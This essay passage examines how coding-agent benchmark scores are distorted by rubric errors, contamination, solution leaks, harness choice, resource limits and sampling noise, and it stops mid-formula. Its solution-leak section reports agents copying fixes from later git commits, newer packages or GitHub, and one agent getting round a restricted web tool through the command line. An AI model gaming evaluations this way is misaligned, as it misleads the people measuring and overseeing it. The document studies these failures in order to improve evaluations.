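Cognition has a commercial interest in FrontierCode's rankings. It sells Devin, one of the harnesses in the version 1.1 results, and trains its own coding models. It also has commercial ties to the companies at the top of the ranking. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) presents Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and one of FrontierCode's makers, as an enthusiastic user of Claude, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes praise for that model's performance in Devin.

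None of this shows that the scores are biased, and one result is some evidence against bias. SWE-2, probably the successor to Cognition's SWE-1.6 judging by its name, fell from third to sixth among the eight models when Cognition introduced version 2.0.

The bigger difficulty is that other researchers can't audit the grading rubrics as they audited SWE-bench's tests, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Most of the faults in SWE-bench's tests were found only because its tasks were public. Cognition keeps its tasks private for a good reason, to stop models from training on them, and it offers to evaluate any developer's model.

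Cognition's main evidence for FrontierCode's accuracy is its own comparison with other benchmarks, but its announcement makes two different claims about the result. In one place, Cognition says FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, which counts only false acceptances. In another, it says FrontierCode makes 81% fewer classification errors than "other leading benchmarks", which counts false rejections too. An 81% reduction is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, because it would turn an error rate of 20% into 3.8% but a rate of 5% into about 1%.

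Lu and colleagues did take more care over the rubrics than the makers of most earlier benchmarks took over their tests:

- Each task's author tried to get a high score with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution, and Devin looked for further ways to cheat.
- The author also wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference, to see whether the rubric would reject it.
- To calibrate the rubric, the author wrote four solutions of different quality, which had to receive suitably different scores.
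- An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random sample themselves.

The second check is especially valuable, but most of ExpertCrowd-SWE's tasks lack it. These checks should remove many obvious faults. However, they mostly test the rubric against solutions its own author thought of, and they can't show whether another maintainer of the same project would agree with the author.

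METR's baseline suggests that such disagreement is common, since its maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. There are signs of it in FrontierCode 2.0 too, where the reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says its reviews often found rare cases that the merged code handled wrongly, and one automated audit found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. These corrections improve the reference solutions, but they also suggest that FrontierCode's standard is sometimes stricter than the one maintainers apply in practice, so a real project might have accepted a patch that scores zero.

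Model judges add errors of their own, and each additional blocker raises the chance of rejecting a good patch. If each blocker independently failed 2% of good patches, ten blockers would reject 18% of them and 14 would reject 25%. Cognition limits this risk by preferring ordinary tests wherever a program can decide the answer and using models mainly for qualities such as readability. The calibration solutions help too, but four per task are too few to measure a judge's error rate on any one criterion.

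A proper validation would have several maintainers grade the same agent-written patches without seeing the model's verdicts. Researchers could then compare how often the model agrees with a maintainer with how often two maintainers agree. They would need to report false acceptances and false rejections separately for each kind of criterion, because even a useless judge can have high overall agreement. For example, if 90% of patches meet a criterion, a judge that approves every patch is right 90% of the time.

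FrontierCode would also benefit from a human baseline like METR's, because Lu and colleagues give no score for human developers working from the same short descriptions. Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1% on version 2.0 would be close to human performance if careful developers averaged 60%, but far below it if they averaged 95%.

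## Can the agent already know the answer, or find it during the run?

The fix for Django's username bug is public in the developers' pull request, later releases of Django and many copies of the code. A model may have been trained on it (contamination), or an agent may find it while working on the task (a solution leak).

Contamination happens before the run, so an evaluator can't undo it by changing the container. A solution leak depends on what the agent can reach from the container, and it can happen even when the task is newer than the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made this distinction in a November 2025 post about its own agent tests.

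An agent is more likely to know or find the answer to a repository task than to a newly written problem such as HumanEval's. When a task is taken from a project's history, the issue, the fix, the tests and often the release notes were public before the benchmark existed. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source repositories in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. More than half of the fixes were still present in the projects' code.

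### What models can recite

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified included a search for contamination. For every task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the issue, the gold patch and the tests, then used it to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw details out of each model, adapting its questions along the way. A judge model rated how much each response revealed beyond what the prompt contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given away the solution.

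OpenAI found that all three models could reproduce details of some tasks or fixes. It published one example from each, and they are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier `django__django-11099` and produced the username fix, including the file path and line numbers. Its pattern began with `^`, as in the gold patch, although the original bug report had proposed `\A`. The model had almost certainly seen the developers' fix or a later version of Django.
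- GPT-5.2 received the identifier of another Django task and part of the issue's title. It recalled the two lines that the fix adds, but put them in the wrong place. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, yet the recalled version gives up before Django has looked for the username under other field names. It would break logins on a site that identifies users by email address.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy. The fix deletes those lines, so they belong to the older code, which an agent can read in the container anyway. The model had memorised part of Astropy, but this example doesn't show that it had seen the fix.

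Evidence also suggests that memory affects results. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A model is more likely to pass over-strict tests like these if it remembers the developers' choices.

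The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if memory explains all of those passes, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. The effect could be smaller, because the model may have guessed some of the names, or larger, because memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could recall. Even then, we couldn't tell from that number how much memory inflated the scores, since a model may be able to recite a fix that it could also have worked out.

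### How much does memory raise scores?

An earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), tested models' memory by giving them only an issue and the project's name and asking which file needed fixing. The best model identified the correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified issues, while no model exceeded 53% on issues from seven other popular Python projects. The gap remained when the researchers left out issues that mentioned a file path.

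They also removed the functions that each fix changes and asked models to write them again. On Verified, up to 34.9% of the five-token sequences in a model's answers matched the developers' code. On mostly newer issues from the same projects, the highest figure was 18.2%.

These results suggest that models have memorized material from Verified, but a model can learn where a project keeps its login code without memorizing a particular fix. An experienced Django developer could also name many of the right files. The tests didn't measure whether memorization helped an agent solve any tasks.

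*Schrödinger's Code Repository* came closer to measuring the effect of memory on scores by disguising the repositories. The largest drop, 14.4 points, comes from 300 tasks that the researchers picked because models showed the strongest signs of remembering them. For the three models that attempted all 500 tasks, scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. Rewording only the issue lowered scores by at most two points, while renaming files, functions and classes lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4. Familiar names therefore seem to help models more than familiar issue text does.

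A disguise could also lower scores by making the code harder to follow. To check this, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 with the disguise and 19 without it. This supports the memory explanation only weakly, because the disguise had reduced the model's passes on Verified by about a quarter, and a similar reduction here would have been only four or five tasks.

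*BenchChecker* removes tasks a model has probably seen. It first tests whether the model can complete rare snippets from a repository, to judge whether it was in the training data. It then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training cutoff. Without the suspect tasks, the top ten submissions' scores on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 40%.

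This estimate is rough. In Verified, the medium group contains only tasks that reviewers expected to take one to four hours, at most 45 in all. The remaining tasks may also be harder for other reasons, since many involve code the developers later rewrote. Wu and colleagues found that the relative drop shrank from 40% for 2023 submissions to 5% for 2025 submissions, which they attribute to newer models generalising better.

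Exposure may be getting worse. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested recent base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some models reproduced whole test questions and reference answers. Counting every leaked item as a failure lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. This correction is probably too harsh, because a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them.

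More exposure to a benchmark's solutions doesn't necessarily inflate a model's score more. In experiments with small models and mathematics problems, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that further training on fresh data reduced the effect of contamination. Two models that have seen the same solution may therefore benefit from it by different amounts.

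### Answers left within reach

Most projects record their history with Git, which stores each change as a commit. Returning a repository to its base commit restores the old files, but later commits can remain in the repository. `git log` normally lists only the commits that led to the current state, but `git log --all` can also list later ones, including the fix.

In 2025, users discovered that SWE-bench's containers still held commits made after the version of the code that the agent starts from. The maintainers' code for removing these commits had missed some. They released new images without the later history, and Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports further cleaning in early 2026. The maintainers believed that the leak had affected very few runs, although at first they had no automatic way to check old logs. CAISI searched its own logs and found that Claude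 Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later commits, but never the fix for the task it was working on.

SWE-Bench Pro's public containers had the same flaw. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), some models scored about the same with the later history as without it. But two Qwen models scored 17% and 21% higher when instructed to inspect the history than they did on the cleaned version. A leak may therefore go unnoticed until someone changes the prompt or tests a different model.

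Installed software can also reveal that a fix exists. Jain describes a task about a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for handling data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy was new enough to include the fix. The agent concluded that the developers had already fixed the bug and began searching for their fix.

An agent with unrestricted network access can download newer code. CAISI saw OpenAI's o3 use Python's package installer to download the latest version of a library and read the corrected source. Blocking one tool may not be enough to stop an agent from looking up the answer online. Badertdinov reports that after the SWE-rebench team removed later commits from its images, Claude Code used a web tool to fetch the original GitHub discussion. When the team restricted that tool, the agent fetched the discussion from the command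 line instead.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the same problem with tasks for training a model. In one check after the history was cleaned, the agent still downloaded the repository or the developers' change from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions.

### How much do solution leaks raise scores?

Successful cheating on SWE-bench Verified was rare in CAISI's 2025 logs. Of five models that attempted 498 tasks each, only o3 passed any by looking up newer code, and it did so twice. CAISI also counted five cases in which an agent passed the tests without doing the task, all by o4-mini.

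Jain's later study found far more copying. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding editor and its own model, Composer 2.5. An AI auditor read the logs of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Cursor then replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked network access except for package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

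The score fell much less than the 63% might suggest. If Opus 4.8 had failed every task on which it had copied the fix, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It could evidently pass most of those tasks without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some of the fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result for an unnamed frontier model, which copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark.

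Leaks can change rankings because some agents use them more than others. These are some of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model's reasoning-effort setting in brackets where one applies:

| Model | Standard set-up | Restricted set-up | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
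| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 falls from second place to last among these five. Cursor had no commercial reason to exaggerate that drop, although it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. The restrictions remove legitimate help, such as documentation, so they could lower scores even if the agent copied nothing. That effect is probably small, because Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark.

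Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models copy more often, but the results for Claude Opus 5 don't fit that trend. With the network open, Opus 5 contacted sites that host code in only 32 of its 642 runs on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. The older Opus 4.8 found the fix online in 57% of its runs. However, the two studies used different prompts and containers, and Jain found that telling agents to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to copy.

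### What each defence costs

No single measure prevents both contamination and solution leaks in public tasks.

| Defence | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the model | Remembering the fix | The agent finds the fix online | Constant work to make and check new tasks |
| Private code | Remembering the fix or finding it online | The code leaks, or a model company trains on it | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks |
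| Restrictive licences | Training on the code | Companies ignore the licence or train on copies | Fewer projects to choose from |
| Marker strings | Training on the benchmark's files | Copies without the marker enter the training data | Very little |
| Cleaned history | Finding the fix in later commits | The agent finds it in a package or online | Sometimes the loss of useful older history |
| Blocked network | Looking up the fix | The model remembers it, or it is in the container | No online documentation or new packages |

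Each month, SWE-rebench collects tasks from the previous month's issues and tests about 30 models on them. SWE-bench-Live also keeps adding recent issues. Badertdinov considers dated tasks the only way to keep an open benchmark free of contamination. However, a task is sure to be uncontaminated only for models trained before its date, so a task from March may be new to one model but in the training data of another released in December. Each month's set is also small and different from the last, which makes it hard to tell whether models have improved or the tasks have become easier. Because the fixes are already on GitHub, SWE-rebench still needs clean containers and a restricted network to keep agents from finding them.

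Licences and markers work only if AI companies cooperate. A marker is a unique piece of text that benchmark makers put in their files so that companies can find those files and exclude them from training data. OpenAI recommends strict use of markers and password protection for published benchmarks. But a marker in the benchmark's files doesn't cover the original pull request or the project's later code. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and datasets.

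SWE-Bench Pro uses projects with copyleft licences to discourage training on them. OpenAI's probe found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. The licences may have helped, but Pro is also newer and has had less time to spread. A forum post about an audit called *AgentSeal* reports copies of some Pro repositories in forks, course projects and generated datasets, while other Pro repositories appear much cleaner. The audit also found 148 cases in which code from the hidden tests was visible in the public pull request, though this doesn't show that any model trained on it.

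Evaluators have more control over the container. They can delete only the commits made after the base commit, as SWE-rebench does, so that the agent can still learn from the earlier history why the developers wrote the code as they did. Replacing the whole history with a single commit is simpler but removes that information. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version that gives the agent a new one-commit history and keeps the original in a hidden folder for grading. An agent that searched the whole disk might find that folder, so storing the original history outside the container would be safer.

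Some evaluators forbid certain commands instead. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that bans `git log` and `git show`. If an agent's settings can't enforce the ban, any successful run that used either command counts as a failure. An agent can therefore fail for reading old commits that a developer would normally consult. The evaluation also bans web access, even though the paper acknowledges that agents may miss information behind links in the issue.

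The strength of a network block depends on what it leaves open. The Center for AI Safety blocks a list of GitHub addresses, but other sites host copies of the code. Cursor allows package downloads, so an agent could install a corrected version of the library, as o3 did. Limiting downloads to packages released before the base commit would prevent this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* allows a connection only to the model, so the container must already hold everything the task needs. This also keeps changes in online services from affecting the tests, but it can't stop a model from recalling fixes it has memorized, so the leading score of 99.4% could still include some of them.

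Private code, such as SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set, offers the best protection against both problems, provided it stays private. An agent can use the internet normally because the answer isn't there. But testing a company's model usually means sending the company parts of the code, so the benchmark's makers have to trust it not to train on them. The benchmark's held-out set gives less protection. Its tasks are unpublished, but they come from open-source projects, so a model may have seen the fixes in training and an agent could find them online.

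Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) describes a benchmark based on private codebases licensed from companies. One task is to repair a billing service that issues invoices without tax. Each business follows different rules, and the agent has to work with an external tax service. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times, for 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%.

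Those results cover only ten tasks, so each task is worth ten percentage points. Specific Labs is a commercial company, and outsiders can't check the private code for unfair tests. Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, but the 60-point gap between the two benchmarks is not an estimate of contamination, because Real-SWE's instructions leave more for the agent to discover and its tasks can involve several connected services. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would need public and private tasks of similar difficulty, with equally clear instructions and fair tests.

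## How much of a score comes from the harness, the hardware and the time limit?

An agent can fix the Django username bug with a text search and two small edits, so almost any computer is powerful enough. Other tasks involve compiling a large program, training a model or running tests that use several gigabytes of memory. Whether an agent finishes them depends partly on its container's limits. If there is too little memory, the system kills the agent's programs. With too few processors, a build may run past the time limit, and without a network the agent can't download a package that would handle much of the task.

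A container's memory limit can determine which models pass a task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, gives an example from Terminal-Bench. The task `bn-fit-modify` involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing Python's usual data-science packages. With plenty of memory this works, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which takes far less memory.

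### Guaranteed memory and hard limits

The software that runs containers has two memory settings, a guaranteed allocation that it reserves for a container and a hard limit at which it kills the container. Suppose a task has a guaranteed allocation of 4 gigabytes, and the agent's tests normally use 3.5 but need 4.3 for one second. The run continues if the hard limit is 12 gigabytes, but if the hard limit is also 4, the software kills the container and the attempt fails, however good the agent's code is.

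When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard because the two setups enforced resource limits differently. Anthropic's system treated each task's stated resources as both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard used a different provider, which let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

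Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Resources available | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the task states | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | Within noise |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

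Giving containers up to three times the stated resources reduced crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had passed, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from approaches that had not been possible before, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

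The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, equivalent to three or four tasks.

The Terminal-Bench experiment is good evidence because only the resources changed. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several Claude models, though it did not test other companies' models rigorously. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, a 2026 paper, cites similar findings from the AI company AI21, where container allocations affected pass rates across more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs.

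Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers state both memory settings for each task, and set the hard limit high enough to absorb brief spikes but not so high that it changes the score. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the stated resources met that standard. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of any lead of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

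### Time limits can look like harness differences

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an agent from OpenBlock Labs that seemed to have taken first place. The company had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, although the limit for most tasks was five. The maintainers removed the score because a longer limit makes a task easier. OpenBlock Labs then resubmitted its results with the correct limits and came first again, so in this case the agent did not need the extra time to rank first.

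The time limit can matter much more when one harness works more slowly than another. Buchanan and colleagues compared OpenAI's Codex with Terminus-2, a simple command-line harness, on the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the default time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When they extended the limits to as much as 32 times the default, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five.

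Most of Codex's apparent advantage was therefore speed. Speed is useful to someone waiting for an answer, but a reader who saw only the default scores might think GPT-5.4 couldn't do the tasks in Terminus-2, when often it just needed longer. Gemma 4 31B and two small Qwen models also solved more tasks with longer limits, but their scores levelled off well before the longest limit.

More than half of the failed attempts at the default limits ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, but these figures don't show which harness is faster because the two ran different models.

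When the limit is in minutes, an agent's score also depends on how quickly the model's provider responds. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it hasn't measured the effect. A limit on tokens avoids this problem. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new input and output per task, plus 20 million tokens that the model rereads from a cache. Agents almost never reach these limits unless they get stuck in a loop.

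Evaluators also differ in how they grade attempts that run out of time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* stops the agent after about 50 minutes and grades whatever patch exists. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit on 78 tasks and still passed 65 of them, presumably because it had already fixed the code and was still checking it. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives zero to any attempt that exceeds the time limit. Under that rule, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have scored about 85% on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* instead of 94.9%.

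### When the harness makes a difference

Published results differ widely on how much a model's score changes between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three models in three harnesses each, and the gap between a model's best and worst scores was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a better harness to help.

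*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the most careful comparison because Liu and Han also reran models in the same harness to measure how much results vary by chance. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points.

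There were two large exceptions, both involving OpenCode:

- With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses on the larger set. The likely cause is a cap on the length of each response. Claude Code asks the model to continue when a response reaches the cap, but OpenCode doesn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed.
- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, in two runs of each. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than two points apart.

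The harness can also make a large difference when context and time are tightly limited. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context and 480 seconds per attempt. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with a harness that kept the whole conversation. It solved 72 when the harness instead shortened old command output as the context filled up and stepped in if the agent repeated itself or stalled.

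These results are reasonably consistent. A harness makes a large difference when it wastes a limited resource, such as time or context, or mishandles a problem such as a cut-off response. When limits are generous, a capable model usually does about the same in any good harness. This doesn't explain some gaps, including the 14-point one. Many published comparisons also rest on a single run of each combination of model and harness.

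The harness often affects cost more than the score. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the extra cost comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that a harness sends with every step, about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses despite its short instructions, because the model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step sent the growing conversation again.

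### One common harness or each model's own?

An evaluator can run every model in the same harness or run each in the one its maker provides. The Center for AI Safety uses Terminus-2 for every model on SWE-Bench Pro to make the comparison fair. It also ran three OpenAI models in Codex and compared its results with the scores the models' makers had reported.

| Model | Maker's reported score | Codex | Terminus-2 |
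|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |

When the Center for AI Safety ran both models in the Terminus-2 harness, Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points, whereas GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the figures published by the models' makers. The harness may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the Center also blocked access to GitHub and hid the projects' history, which the makers may not have done.

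The case for a common harness is that a difference in scores can't come from one company having built better tools. Using a common harness also makes results easier to repeat, since an evaluator can keep the same version of a simple open-source harness for years. Commercial harnesses change often, and Liu and Han cite a finding that popular ones release more than two updates a day.

However, a common harness can suit some models better than others. The OpenAI models in the table all did worse in Terminus-2, and the smaller two lost more than 12 points. Training may be one reason. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another. A model's own harness is also closer to what its customers use, so its scores give them a better idea of what to expect. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* similarly says that measuring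 the best current performance requires products such as Claude Code, even though they make results harder to reproduce.

Testing each model in its own developer's harness isn't always an option. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard runs Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex, but it also runs Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models.

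For choosing a coding product, the most useful results come from the harness the buyer would use. The models themselves are better compared by running them all in the same harness, and ideally repeating the comparison in another to check that their order stays the same. In both cases, the ranking should list combinations of model and harness. Artificial Analysis does this and also gives each reasoning setting its own row.

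### New settings call for new runs

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI changed its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. It then retested important models, and the same models scored significantly higher. Because Epoch AI changed all three at once, the new scores don't show which change helped most. Someone who compared a model's old score with a newer model's new score would mistake part of the improvement for progress in AI. To prevent this, Epoch AI gave the new set-up its own version number, 2.0.0, and left earlier results out of its default graph.

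Terminal-Bench made a similar change in August 2026. For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues had raised tight limits to about one and a half times what the reference solution and its tests needed. That ensures the reference solution can finish, but a slower valid approach might not. For version 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they expected agents to need, then chose lower settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit.

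The best models rarely or never reach that limit. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached it and also exceeded its maximum response length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer responses, so some of these failures may come from the configuration.

A generous time limit makes the score a better measure of what an agent can eventually do, but the score then doesn't show how much work the agent needed. On the 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 61.8% at a total cost of about $7,300, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58.2% for about $600. Each score has a margin of error of around three points, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in ability. An evaluator who relaxes the time limit should publish cost and running time next to the score, as Artificial Analysis does.

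### What a report has to state

The command that Terminal-Bench gives for running version 4.0 specifies the benchmark and its version, which determines the tasks and their resource limits. It also specifies the company that runs the containers (Modal), the harness (Claude Code), the model (Claude Sonnet 5) and the number of attempts per task (five). Publishing this command with a score would give readers more information than many leaderboards do. But it doesn't include the version of Claude Code, the reasoning effort or the date, all of which could affect the result.

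*Position* proposes that leaderboards require submissions to report the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a digest of the environment. Repeating a result also requires the settings below, each listed with an example from a published evaluation.

| What to state | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version and which tasks ran | 484 of 500 tasks, with one test list amended | Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page |
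| Model and reasoning effort | Claude Opus 5.5, "max" | Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard |
| Harness, its version and any changed settings | Claude Code 2.1.278, web tools disabled | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* |
| Processors, guaranteed memory and hard limit | 8 processors and 16 GB per task | Center for AI Safety |
| Limits on time, tokens and steps | 50 minutes, no limit on steps or cost in mini-SWE-agent | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* |
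| What happens to unfinished work | Scores zero | Artificial Analysis |
| Network access | Connection to the model only | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* |
| Attempts per task and rules for repeating them | Three attempts, with up to ten reruns if the provider blocks one for safety reasons | Artificial Analysis |

In their analysis of why agents failed, Buchanan and colleagues left out attempts that ended in infrastructure errors, which made up about 27% of the original total. An evaluator who counted those attempts as failures would report a much lower score for the same agents.

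The Center for AI Safety's report is fairly complete, but it doesn't specify whether its 16 gigabytes is the guaranteed allocation, the hard limit or both. Anthropic's experiment shows that an evaluator trying to repeat the result would need to know which.

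## How many runs and tasks does it take to tell two agents apart?

Even if an evaluator fixes the model, the harness and the hardware limits, an agent's score has two sources of error. The agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The tasks are also a small sample of those the benchmark's makers could have chosen, and another sample would have given a different score.

Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that most people care about the ability behind the score, and for them both sources matter. The second doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which agent does better on these particular tasks.

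### The error in one score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If an agent attempts n tasks once each and passes a share p of them, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of an 80% score on 500 tasks is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. For a 50% score on 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, it is 6.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true rate behind the 50% score could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 62%.

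Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this error into its two parts. An agent has some chance of passing each task. Let T be the variance of that chance from one task to another, and R the average variance between runs of the same task. With K runs per task,

standard error = √((T + R/K) / n).

Extra runs shrink only R. In one of Miller's examples, the agent's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes T = 1/12 and R = 1/6. Applied to two sizes of benchmark, those values give these standard errors:

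| Runs per task | 89 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 3.1 | 1.3 |

Running 500 tasks once gives a smaller error than running 89 tasks any number of times.

Published margins of error sometimes leave out the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals for covering only the variation between runs. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% ± 1.8 on 89 tasks. If the ± 1.8 is a 95% interval for run-to-run variation over five runs of each task, including the choice of tasks would widen it to about ± 6.

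### How much the same agent varies

The largest measurement of run-to-run variation comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models in two harnesses, with two sampling settings for each model, and ran every combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of the ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across combinations, with a median of 1.5.

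One of the two settings was a temperature of zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next token. The scores still varied, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can change which token is ranked most likely. On one Django task, the first 93 tokens of two such runs were identical, but then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

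Bjarnason and colleagues used these figures for a power analysis, which calculates how much data an experiment needs to detect a difference of a given size. They aimed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference, each agent needs

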